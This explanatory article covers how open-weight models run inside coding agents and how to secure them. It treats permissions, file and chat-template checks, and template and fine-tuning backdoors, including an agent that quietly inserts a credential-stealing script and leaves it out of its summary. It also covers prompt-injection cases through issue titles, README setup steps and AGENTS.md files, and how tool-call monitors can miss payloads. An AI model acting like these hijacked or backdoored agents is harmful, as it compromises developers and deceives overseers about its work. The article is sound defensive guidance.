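# Open-weight models in agent frameworks and coding tools: security, permissions and accountability

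## What changes when a downloaded model is given tools

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, the DeepSeek models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Some publishers also release their training code or data, but the weights are enough to run the model without the publisher's servers and usually without the publisher's knowledge.

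A downloaded model's weights are a very large file of numbers. Serving software such as vLLM or Ollama loads the file and responds to requests, but the model's output is only text. For the model to do more than produce text, someone has to put a harness around it, which is software that builds its prompts, carries out the actions its output specifies and returns the results. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode are harnesses, as are general agent frameworks. The model specifies each action in a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool (read a file, run a command) and gives its arguments.

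A firm of a dozen people that sells invoicing software might connect an open-weight model to a coding agent that runs in the terminal. The firm keeps its code in a repository with a public issue tracker, where anyone can report a bug. When a developer asks the agent to fix a numbered issue, it reads the report, finds and edits the faulty code, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that a colleague can review before it joins the main code.

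### One turn of the agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes the sequence for Codex, the company's terminal agent. Other harnesses follow much the same pattern.

The harness first assembles a prompt. For the invoicing firm, the prompt would contain definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask permission, the firm's standing instructions, the current directory and, last, the developer's request. Each message has a role, and the roles have an order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. The server then joins the messages into one continuous text. For an open-weight model, it uses a chat template, a set of formatting rules that marks which parts come from the system, the user, the model or a tool.

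The model responds to that text by generating more text, such as a call to the shell tool with a command that fetches the bug report. Some models write such calls in JSON, a common data format, while others write a line that looks like Python code or wrap the call in tags. The serving software therefore needs a parser made for the particular model, and according to vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the person who starts the server has to select it.

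In vLLM's automatic mode, the model can answer in prose or call a tool, but nothing forces a tool call's arguments into the right format, and they are sometimes malformed. OpenAI's servers offer a "strict" setting that enforces the format. vLLM accepts this setting so that programs that send it keep working, but ignores it. A firm that moves its harness from OpenAI's servers to its own vLLM servers can therefore lose this guarantee without seeing an error message. vLLM does have modes that enforce the format when the harness requires a tool call, but they don't prevent the model from choosing a bad command.

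The serving software parses the model's tool call and passes it to the harness, which checks it against the deployer's permission rules, if there are any, and runs it. The serving software never accesses the firm's files.

The harness then appends the command's output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The model receives the bug report this way, then the source files, then the test results. The turn ends when the model produces an ordinary message, such as a summary of the fix, instead of a tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before that happens. Codex sends the conversation history with each request rather than relying on the server to store it. When the history grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

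Whoever runs the model server receives the contents of every file the agent opens, as well as the developer's question. A stranger's bug report enters the same stream of text as the firm's own instructions, and only the template's markers distinguish them. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an agent will read.

### What the firm's agent can reach

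OpenCode is a terminal agent that works with a wide range of models. OpenCode's *Tools* lists tools for reading, searching, editing, moving and deleting files, running shell commands, fetching web pages and searching the web. The shell matters most because it has the same access to files, running programs and the network as the person who started the agent.

If a developer at the invoicing firm starts the agent on her own laptop, it can read the repository, the public bug reports, any web page and anything else her account can open, which probably includes login keys and cloud credentials. It can change any file she can change, install packages, and start or stop programs. It can also push branches and open pull requests under her repository login, and make web requests to any address. As part of its normal loop, it sends whatever it reads to the model server.

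Default settings may restrict very little of this. The default policy in OpenCode's *Permissions* allows every action except reading a .env file, where programs often keep passwords; the agent must ask before doing that. It can access files outside the project folder without a prompt. The .env exception applies only to the file-reading tool, so a shell command can print the same file without a prompt. The firm can tighten all of these settings with a few lines of configuration. Other harnesses are more cautious by default. Claude Code asks permission for most actions, as Ollama's *Claude Code* notes for users who want to run it unattended.

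A model with tool access can act before the developer has reviewed what it proposes. If a model in a chat window suggests a command that would wipe the customer database, the developer can close the window. If the same model issues that command as a tool call and the settings allow it, the database is gone before she sees a summary. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards, equates the potential damage from a compromised agent with that from a compromised developer workstation in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*. The comparison assumes that the agent has the developer's full permissions and no approval step, but OWASP notes that many developers run their agents this way.

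A closed model in the same harness could wipe the same database, so these risks are not specific to open weights. HiddenLayer's *How Coding Agents Are Changing Application Risk* (2026) goes further and argues that the real security challenge lies in the harness and in the material and tools it connects to. HiddenLayer sells security products for AI systems and has an interest in presenting the problem as large, but the way the agent loop works supports its argument here. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view of OpenClaw, an open-source framework whose agents run continuously on a user's own device or in the cloud and take requests through messaging apps. OpenClaw can switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others according to cost or availability. With any of them, an instruction in ordinary language can lead to an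 operation on the host machine.

### Which coding tools accept any model

Most popular coding tools now let users supply their own model. OpenCode works with any server that follows OpenAI's request format, and according to OpenCode's *Providers*, it finds models running locally under Ollama, LM Studio or vLLM without manual setup. Models it finds through vLLM start with tools switched off because OpenCode cannot detect whether they support tool calls. Codex has a command-line option for local models and accepts custom providers, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. GitHub added local model support to its Copilot command-line agent in April 2026, as announced in *Copilot CLI now supports BYOK and local models* (2026); BYOK stands for "bring your own key". The Copilot app followed in June, when GitHub (2026) added support for Ollama, LM Studio and any server compatible with OpenAI's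 format. The code editor Zed can also use local models for its AI features, according to Zed's *Use a Local Model*.

A user can direct Claude Code to a local server by changing an address in its settings, and vLLM's *Claude Code* gives the steps for running it with gpt-oss-120b or another model. Anthropic's *LLM gateway* states that the company does not support routing Claude Code to non-Claude models through any gateway, the intermediate server that passes requests on. Anthropic has made no promise to keep this setup working, and a change to Claude Code has already slowed it once. Claude Code began adding to its system prompt a code that changed with every request, which stopped the caching that vLLM relies on for speed from working. Performance fell sharply until vLLM released a fix.

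Not every model works in every harness. Copilot's command-line agent requires a model that can make tool calls, and GitHub recommends one that can take in at least 128,000 tokens, or word fragments, at a time. Ollama suggests 64,000 or more for local models in Claude Code. vLLM warns that the smaller Llama models frequently fail to produce a usable tool call. A harness may also give different models different tools. OpenCode offers its multi-file patch tool only to supported GPT models and gives the others simpler editing tools. The results of a security test on one pairing of model and harness may therefore be a poor guide to the security of another.

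### Four parties, three arrangements

Up to four parties are behind a working agent. The publisher releases the weights, the host runs them on servers, the harness maker builds the agent software, and the deployer puts the agent to work. A single company can fill several of these roles. When a firm uses Claude Code with Anthropic's own service, Anthropic develops the model, hosts it and makes the harness, and the firm is only the deployer. If the invoicing firm runs a Qwen model in OpenCode on its own hardware, it is both host and deployer. Alibaba, the publisher, and the OpenCode team, the harness maker, may have no dealings with each other and may not know that the firm exists.

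Control over the model depends mainly on who hosts it.

| | Closed model on its developer's servers | Open-weight model at a third-party host | Open-weight model on the firm's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the traffic? | The developer and the firm | The host and the firm | The firm |
| Who can change the model? | The developer; sometimes the firm, through a retraining service | The host; the firm too, if it retrains a copy and finds a host to run it | The firm |
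| Who can add filters? | The developer; the firm can add its own | The host; the firm can add its own | The firm |
| Who can suspend a user? | The developer; the firm, for its own staff | The host; the firm, for its own staff | The firm, for its own staff |
| Who can withdraw the model? | The developer | The host, from its own service only | The firm; the publisher can end downloads but cannot reach existing copies |

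The middle column is easy to overlook because people often use "open-weight" and "local" interchangeably. An April 2026 version of OpenCode's *Providers* lists Fireworks AI, Groq, Cerebras and Deep Infra among the companies that host models for others, as well as a Hugging Face service that passes requests to more than 17 providers. Such a host resembles a closed-model developer in daily use. It sees the firm's code, may filter requests and can close the account. Its terms determine what it keeps and for how long. The firm's advantage is that if it falls out with the host, it can take the same weights to a competitor or run them itself.

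A developer can also move from the right-hand column to the middle one without much thought. Ollama connects Claude Code both to models on the user's machine and to larger ones on Ollama's cloud. If a colleague reports that the agent "runs on Ollama", the firm still does not know whether its source code stays on the user's machine or is sent to Ollama's cloud.

### Gains and losses

For a firm with confidential code, the strongest attraction of a local model is that the code can stay on the premises. OWASP recommends self-hosted tools, or air-gapped ones that are cut off from outside networks, for classified, regulated or highly sensitive projects. GitHub says that in offline mode, Copilot's command-line agent sends no telemetry and contacts only the user's chosen model server. A local model also makes the harness easier to examine. Docker's documentation for Model Runner, which serves models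 on a user's own machine, includes a command that displays the requests Claude Code sends to the model.

Running the model locally, however, closes only one of the channels through which data can leave. By default, Codex sends anonymous usage and health data to OpenAI. OpenAI says that the data identify no one and omit the commands themselves, and users can turn the reporting off. Data also leave through web searches and anything the agent's shell sends out. Whether data stay in-house therefore depends on the whole configuration, including but not limited to where the weights are stored.

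A downloaded model also stays the same until its owner changes it. The invoicing firm can test a model in March and know in September that it is running the same weights, whereas the developer of a closed model can change it from one day to the next. If a third party hosts the model, the firm can be less certain, because it has to trust the host about which weights are loaded.

The firm can also study and retrain the model, or benefit when others do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. But retraining can weaken a model's safeguards, even when the changes are well meant.

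Finally, no supplier can cut off a firm's access to a model stored on the firm's own disk. Suppliers do use that power over other models, sometimes for ordinary commercial reasons. For example, Anthropic prohibits customers from using their Claude subscriptions inside OpenCode, and OpenCode stopped bundling the plugins that made this possible. A firm that relied on those plugins would have had to change its routine or its payment plan.

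A publisher cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI releases. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model, outside evaluators found that it flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If it stopped offering the file, the existing copies would remain in use. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, also makes this point and adds that users can get around built-in safeguards by retraining the model or wording their requests cleverly. Filters that a publisher supplies alongside the weights are even easier to remove, because users can leave them out. Open models also tend to pass through more parties before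 reaching a deployer. Casper and colleagues note that any of these parties can introduce a harmful behaviour, and that a long chain makes it harder to work out who is accountable.

Much of this worry concerns people who set out to misuse a model. The invoicing firm has no wish to strip out safeguards, but it goes without services that a closed-model customer gets automatically, including ready-made filters and a provider that can notice odd patterns of use. The difference is clearest with repairs. If researchers discover that a model readily obeys a certain kind of planted instruction, the developer of a closed model can change it for every customer at once. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a better version, but the invoicing firm will keep running the old one until someone there learns about the replacement and installs it.

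## Checking the model before it gets any tools

Before giving a model access to its repository, the invoicing firm can check which model it has, whether the files are the ones the publisher released, whether the server runs them as the publisher intended and, with more effort, whether anyone trained it to behave in ways the firm would not want. A good result on any of these checks rules out one source of problems, but it doesn't show that the model is fit to run commands.

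### Which model it is

A product's name may reveal nothing about the model it runs on. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) reports that it scored 61.3 on Cursor's in-house benchmark, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2. Users later spotted references to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and pressed Cursor for an explanation. Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing that went into the final model.

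Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, and described an authorised commercial partnership, with Fireworks AI as the host. But on launch day, customers could not have applied a policy on Chinese models or known which security tests of the base model to look up.

A November 2026 report by Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and of the House select committee on China, covers three companies: Cursor's developer Anysphere, the food delivery company DoorDash and the rental platform Airbnb. After seven months of document requests and briefings, the chairmen concluded that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product without disclosing where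 it came from.

It is uncertain how widely open-weight models are used. Uren (2026), in a column on the report, cites data from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests on to many different models. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of its American traffic. The chairmen warn that such figures could drastically understate the real use, because a model on a company's own servers leaves no billing record. The figure could also overstate use, because OpenRouter's customers are people who shop around among models, and a company with a direct contract with OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't show up in its data.

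More than 100,000 models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, are adapted from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper that longform.social summarises. The description "a Qwen model" could therefore refer to any of them.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) reports that one of the chairmen's twelve recommendations is an "AI bill of materials". Software companies already publish parts lists for their programs, so that when someone finds a flaw in a common component, customers can check whether they have it. For the invoicing firm's agent, a useful list would name the base model and its exact version, whoever retrained it, whoever compressed it, the chat template and the version of the serving software. Cursor's customers would have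 seen Kimi on such a list from the first day. But the list depends on every party in the chain filling in its part truthfully, and a company that renames a model to hide its origin would presumably leave the origin off the list too.

A model's origin can matter regardless of how the model behaves. Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The chairmen want to bar such models from federal contract work, and the Trump administration is considering requiring companies to disclose their use, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. If one of the invoicing firm's customers is a federal contractor, the firm may have to answer questions about its model's origin even if the model has never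 caused a problem.

The report has less on what a Chinese model might do to the company that runs it. The chairmen write that the risks are rising and that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in the models' behaviour. Uren calls this "a bit handwavy" and replies that the same is true of any AI system, wherever it comes from. The criticism seems fair, because the concrete cases in the chairmen's foreword concern what other people do with these models, such as an attacker who breached South Korean banks with a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Those cases don't help the invoicing firm judge whether the Qwen model on its own server will leak its code.

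DoorDash's precautions, which Uren quotes from the report, are more useful to a firm in that position, and each would make just as much sense for an American model. DoorDash checks model files against cryptographic hashes, allows only secure file formats, and treats the model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted.

### Whose files they are

A search for a popular model on Hugging Face returns the publisher's upload, copies that other people have compressed or repackaged, and fine-tuned versions, which someone has trained further for a particular purpose. The copies outnumber the originals because publishers typically release full-precision weights, which need more memory than most users have. Volunteers compress the weights and upload the result, usually as GGUF, a format that stores the weights, settings and chat template in a single file.

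In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026. GGUF accounted for roughly 90% of the compressed models there. A developer who wants a version of a model that fits on her workstation is therefore quite likely to use a file uploaded by someone she doesn't know. She will probably pick the one with the most downloads, although a download count shows little beyond popularity.

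Some model file formats are dangerous to open. Older model files often use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data. Python carries out those instructions while loading the file, so a malicious file can take over the machine before the model runs. The harness's permission settings can't prevent this because the harness isn't involved yet. The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only numbers and a description of how they are arranged. Some repositories also include Python files that the loading software will run if the user turns on an option to trust remote code. The firm should leave that option off unless someone has read the files.

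GGUF contains no pickled code either, but its chat template is a small program, usually written in Jinja2, that the serving software runs on every request. In 2024 a security researcher, Patrick Peng, reported that llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, ran the template without restricting what it could do. A crafted model file could therefore run commands on the computer that loaded it. The library's developers fixed the flaw, but the safety of a "safe" format still depends on keeping the software that reads it up to date.

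A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing a single byte of the file changes the hash. If the firm's copy has the same hash as the publisher's, the two files are identical. If the hash in September matches the one from March, nobody has swapped the model in between. A matching hash doesn't show that the file was harmless to begin with. It also doesn't help much if the firm takes both the file and the hash from the same stranger's page, since anyone who altered the file could have updated the hash too.

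Compressing a model changes its files throughout, so the firm cannot check a compressed copy against the original's hash. Fogel and colleagues also point out that GGUF files circulate without signatures or any record of who made them or from which model. To avoid relying on such files, the firm can use a compressed version from the publisher's own account, if there is one, or download the full-precision weights and compress them itself. Doing its own compression takes disk space and perhaps an afternoon, but it removes an unknown party from the supply chain.

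None of this works for a model at a third-party host, where the firm can only test how the model behaves.

### Why the same weights behave differently

An intact model can still malfunction because of the software around it. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes the best-documented case, in which a developer tried to reproduce the tool-calling performance of Moonshot's Kimi K2 on his own vLLM server. In Moonshot's test of 4,000 requests, the model made 1,286 tool calls on Moonshot's servers, all valid. On the developer's server, with weights from Moonshot's repository, it managed 218.

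He traced the failures to three faults, none of them in the weights. The most damaging was a missing marker at the end of the prompt that signals the model's turn to respond. Kimi's template code had an optional setting that added the marker, but it didn't declare the setting explicitly. As a security precaution, vLLM passes on only declared settings, so it dropped this one without an error message. The model then continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering.

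The next fault was that vLLM converted empty messages into a different data structure, which the template then printed into the prompt as a fragment of code. The last fault was in the parser, which required the identifier of each tool call to be in one exact form and discarded the whole call if the model wrote it slightly differently. This problem rarely arises on Moonshot's servers, because they rewrite old identifiers into the standard form before the model reads them.

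Moonshot corrected the template, and the number of valid calls rose to around 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007), but still only 76% of attempted calls were valid. Looking into the remaining errors, the developer found that the model sometimes called tools that the request hadn't offered, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's servers prevent this with a component that restricts the model to the names of the available tools. vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

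These faults distort security tests as well as reducing quality. An agent whose tool calls mostly fail will seem hard to hijack, because the attacker's calls fail along with the user's. If the firm tested a model in that state and later fixed the template, the agent would become more capable and the test result would no longer be valid.

Hosted models have the same problem. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* states that Kimi K2 performs inconsistently across hosts and that users had no easy way to check, so the company published its test and each host's results. In the November 2025 round of Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the Kimi K2 Thinking model made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's standard service, 1,984 on its faster one and 1,703 at Fireworks. All the Fireworks calls were valid in form, so a check for malformed output would have found nothing wrong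 there. But the model called tools 13% less often at Fireworks than on Moonshot's standard service, a far larger gap than the one between Moonshot's own two services.

The test measures how closely a host's responses match those of Moonshot's own service, so it doesn't show whether 13% fewer calls makes an agent worse. Moonshot also sells access to the same model, so it gains when rival hosts look unreliable. But anyone can repeat the test. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* lets a customer send the official prompts to a host and compare the responses with Moonshot's baseline.

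In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which accompanied the later Kimi K2.6, Moonshot AI reports that many complaints about poor benchmark scores came from wrong sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses each word. After ruling those out, Moonshot compared a range of hosts with its own service and found "widespread" differences. Its current test suite has six parts: a check that the host enforces the right settings, two tests with images, a long mathematics test, a tool-calling test and a full coding test, which it hasn't published. A complete run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

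The mathematics test partly checks for damage from quantization, the usual way of compressing a model. A publisher might store each weight in 16 bits, and a quantized copy might use 8 or 4. At 4 bits, the file is about a quarter of its original size, but each weight is less precise. The resulting errors can build up over a long answer, and Moonshot says short benchmarks don't reveal them. An agent's work on a bug can take hundreds of steps, so it resembles the long test more than the short ones.

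Moonshot gives no figures for quantization alone, so it is unclear how much quantization contributes to the difference between hosts. Hosts may not be candid about their quantization either. In a Hacker News discussion titled *Kimi vendor verifier*, the operator of the Glama gateway wrote that he had removed all third-party hosts because some were "obviously lying about their quantization". He offered no data. His complaint still illustrates the difficulty for customers, since a host can compress a model further to save memory and keep selling it under the same name.

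### Tampered templates

The faults in Kimi's template were accidents, but Fogel and colleagues showed that someone could alter a template on purpose. They added fewer than ten lines to the template in ordinary GGUF files and left the weights unchanged. When a request contained a chosen phrase, the template inserted a hidden instruction at the top of the prompt, where models give it the highest priority. Otherwise, it produced the same prompt as the original template. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that also requires no retraining.

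Fogel and colleagues tested this on 18 models and four kinds of serving software. In one experiment, the hidden instruction to give plausible wrong answers reduced average accuracy on simple factual questions from 90% to 15%. In another, they altered the template of a coding model in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The agent built a web application normally. When the developer then made a routine request that contained the phrase, the agent did the work but also added a script that stole login credentials from anyone who opened the application, and it left the script out of its summary.

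Defences against prompt injection did little to stop the attack, because they inspect or mark off material the agent reads, but the attack's instruction comes from the template itself. One defence cut the attack's success rate against a small Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but it also reduced the model's success rate on harmless tasks to zero.

Hugging Face's scanners for malware, unsafe pickle code and other known dangers also raised no warning when the researchers uploaded several of the altered files. Those scanners look for harmful code, and a template that adds a sentence to a prompt contains none. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to the developer of LM Studio, a program for running models locally. Neither had committed to a fix by publication.

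Yet this is among the easiest kinds of tampering to find. A template is readable text, so a firm can extract it from the file and compare it line by line with the publisher's. Fogel and colleagues released a script that does this. They doubt that the method would work at scale, because many organisations customise their templates for good reasons and the comparison would flag every change. That is hardly a problem for a firm with one model and no customisations, where any difference is worth checking. The comparison can also find innocent faults. For example, a copy uploaded before Moonshot's corrections would still contain the template that broke tool calling.

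### Behaviour planted by whoever trained the copy

The weights themselves can't be compared line by line, because they are billions of numbers with no readable meaning. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) showed that a fine-tuned agent can pass standard benchmarks and do its assigned work correctly while making harmful tool calls that it never mentions in its replies. This gives some support to the House chairmen's remark about ordinary evaluations, but the finding applies to anyone who trains or repackages a model, in any country.

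The researchers, from the company Armada, then tried four ways to detect such a model. They planted one harmful command in two small Qwen3 models and trained clean versions for comparison.

| Method | What it needs | Who can run it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each tool call before it runs | The tool calls | Anyone who runs the agent | Caught every instance of the planted command; wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls |
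| Sample the model at high randomness | The weights and a way to recognise a harmful call | Anyone with the weights | Planted command appeared in 2–4% of responses to ordinary requests at the highest setting; never in clean models |
| Measure how far training moved the weights | The original model and a clean counterpart trained with the suspect's recipe | Model-sharing sites and safety teams | Weights had moved 2.2 times as far as the clean counterpart's in the smaller model, 1.5 times in the larger |
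| Run safety and factuality benchmarks | The benchmarks and the same clean counterpart | Model-sharing sites and safety teams | Did not separate the models |

The check on tool calls has two stages. A very small classifier rates every call as safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. On its own, the classifier caught every planted command but also flagged 16% of legitimate calls, or about 33 in a session of 200. Calls that it rates critical therefore go to a second language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies them. This second stage reduces false alarms to three or four in 200.

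The second stage adds an average of about half a second per call, since 43% of the calls in the test went to the second model. That share should be lower in ordinary use because the test set contained so many planted commands. The recommended second model is open-weight, so the firm could run it in-house. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano gave fewer false alarms, at 0.67%, but took nearly four times as long, and using it would mean sending the firm's conversations to OpenAI. An even smaller open model let through two planted commands that the classifier had caught.

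Sampling at high randomness works because the planted behaviour isn't perfectly hidden. At normal settings the altered models almost never produced the command in response to ordinary requests, but they began to do so as the researchers raised the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. At the rates in the table, 100 prompts would give about a seven-in-eight chance of seeing the command at least once, even with the model that produced it least often, and 300 would make it nearly certain. The researchers knew which command to look for, but a firm would have to recognise an unfamiliar one among the nonsense that models tend to produce at such settings. The classifier from the first method might help, but the team hasn't tested it on other payloads.

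The invoicing firm cannot check the model by measuring its weights. Any fine-tuning changes the weights, so the measurements have to be compared with those of a clean model trained in the same way. That requires an accurate account of how the uploader trained the suspect model, and an uploader with something to hide can misstate it. Pallakonda and colleagues have not tested how inaccurate the account can be before the method fails.

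The benchmarks did not detect the alterations because they measure average behaviour, and an altered model behaves normally nearly all the time. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the larger altered model scored within 0.3 points of its clean counterpart. On a test of excessive refusals, the altered models did slightly better. High scores are therefore no evidence against planted behaviour, though people often choose a fine-tuned model because of them.

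The false-alarm rate comes from thousands of different legitimate commands, so it reflects a broad range of normal work, but the 100% detection rate comes from a single harmful command repeated in different conversations. The monitor caught that command in every conversation tested, but it may not catch a different one, especially one that resembles routine work, such as pushing code to an unfamiliar address. If the classifier rated such a command safe, the second model would never see it. The two Qwen3 models have about 4 and 8 billion parameters, while gpt-oss-120b, one of the models that vLLM suggests for Claude Code, has about fifteen times as many as the larger one. It is unknown whether planted behaviour leaks out of models that size at the same rate.

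### A checklist for the invoicing firm

Suppose the firm wants to use OpenCode with a Qwen model running on a vLLM server in its office. A developer has found a compressed, fine-tuned copy of the model that is advertised as better at fixing bugs. It has many downloads, but nobody at the firm has heard of the account that uploaded it.

1. **Identify it.** The developer writes down the base model, its exact version, who fine-tuned it, who compressed it and what the licence allows. If the page doesn't give the fine-tuner's name or methods, the firm has no good way to check for planted behaviour. The simplest answer is to give up the promised improvement and use Alibaba's original.

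2. **Get clean files.** She downloads the safetensors version from Alibaba's own account, with the option to trust remote code switched off and the serving software up to date. If the model is too large, she uses Alibaba's own compressed version or compresses the original herself. She records the hash of the file that the server will load.

3. **Compare the template.** She checks the template in that file against the current one in Alibaba's repository and reads every difference. She then selects the tool-call parser that vLLM specifies for the model.

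4. **Test the tool calls.** Moonshot's test covers only Kimi, so the firm needs a small one of its own. She could take 200 old reports from the public issue tracker, attach OpenCode's tool definitions, and send the same prompts to her server and to Alibaba's hosted version of the model. She counts how often each calls a tool and how many calls are malformed. Since Alibaba will see these prompts, they should contain no private code.

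5. **Watch it with dummy tools.** She gives the model imitation tools that record each call and return canned results without running anything. She goes through the same reports at the normal temperature and again at a high one, looking for calls that the task doesn't explain, such as uploads or reads of credential files. Finding none is mildly reassuring. It says little about how the model would respond to a hostile bug report, which needs separate tests.

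6. **Keep the record and repeat the tests.** The results apply to one combination of weights, template, compression, serving software and harness. When any of these changes, she repeats steps 3 to 5. Even if everything passes, the firm should follow DoorDash and treat each action the model proposes as untrusted.

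## How planted text hijacks an agent, and how to measure the risk

Suppose a stranger opens an issue on the invoicing firm's tracker. He correctly reports that totals are wrong on invoices with two tax rates, and lists the steps to reproduce the fault. One step is to install a small diagnostic package, which he wrote to copy any login keys it finds to his server.

A developer asks the agent to fix the issue. The harness adds the issue report to the same prompt as her request. If the model responds with a tool call that installs the package, the harness runs it with her permissions. The agent may then fix the tax bug, so she would have no obvious reason to look further.

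When an agent acts on planted text in this way, the attacker has hijacked it, although no component has malfunctioned. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for this weakness. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces the weakness to an old computer security problem, the failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Database programmers had the same problem when attackers typed commands into web forms, and they largely solved it by sending commands and data separately. That fix isn't available for a language model, which takes in instructions and data as a single stream of text.

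The chat template marks the bug report as tool output, and publishers can train models to give such text less authority than a user's request. But this learned behavior can fail. One reason, according to interpretability research cited in *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), is that a model can internally represent text written in a user's style as user text, even between the markers for tool output. The research also found that this confusion predicts whether an attack will work.

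One taxonomy sorts planted instructions into six classes. An attacker can present the instruction as part of the task or as overriding it, imitate the markup of a system or user message, disguise the text with an encoding or another language, apply social pressure, invent a fictional scenario, or dictate the form of the reply. Anyone can read an open-weight model's chat template, so imitating its markup takes little guesswork. The tax-rate report can simply ask for an extra package, as real bug reports often do. To refuse, the model would have to judge whether that package serves the developer's purpose, and a careful human could get that wrong.

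### Routes into a coding tool

The closest real case to the invoicing firm's agent involved Cline, a coding agent. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) summarises Adnan Khan's description of an attack chain against Cline's GitHub repository. Cline's developers had set up Claude Code to sort new issues automatically, with permission to run shell commands and to read and write files. Their workflow copied each issue's title into the prompt, so a title written to look like an error message could make the agent run a command the attacker chose. Khan's chain continued from there to Cline's production releases. GMO Flatt Security warns that Claude Code's GitHub integration has powerful permissions by default, which makes it risky to use in any workflow that reads untrusted text.

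Cline's agent ran whenever anyone opened an issue, so the attacker didn't need anyone at Cline to act. The invoicing firm is a little safer because a developer decides which issues to give the agent. But she chooses them by the bugs they describe, and the tax bug is real, so she could still give the agent the issue that reports it.

An attacker can also hijack an agent through a README file. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) against coding agents such as Claude Code. The repository's setup instructions look normal, but the package they install fails on first use with an error message that recommends an initialisation command. The agent runs the command as routine troubleshooting. The command fetches malicious code from the attacker's domain and executes it, giving the attacker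 a remote shell on the developer's machine.

That code is never in the repository, so a reviewer or scanner can't find it there. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* reports 0DIN's advice that agents should show what a command will execute, and that developers should treat setup scripts in unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code. The first recommendation is hard to follow fully, because an attacker can change what the domain returns after the agent checks it but before the command runs.

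Coding tools also read instruction files. OpenAI's Codex and similar tools read a project's conventions from AGENTS.md and treat the file as trusted. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's red team exploited that trust in Codex. The team wrote a Go library that behaved normally on an ordinary computer but, when run inside Codex, wrote its own AGENTS.md. This file instructed the agent to add a five-minute delay to the program and not to mention it. When a developer asked for a small change to a greeting, Codex inserted the delay, along with a comment asking AI summarisers not to mention it.

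OpenAI replied that the attack adds little to the existing risk from a compromised library, which can already run code. That is a fair point, since the library could have edited the program itself. But the agent can make the tampered code look legitimate by putting it in a pull request whose description matches the developer's request.

An attacker can also plant text in a tool description, which is in the prompt before the agent reads any bug report. If the invoicing firm connects its agent to an outside service, such as a search tool for error logs, whoever runs that service writes the tool's description and may be able to change it later.

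Cline's workflow and both demonstrations involved Claude Code or Codex, whose makers' models are closed. Planted text is therefore a problem for agents in general, and open weights can at most change how severe it is.

### How the models compare

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, the open-weight gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login credentials. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that, on one task, DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor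 login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models.

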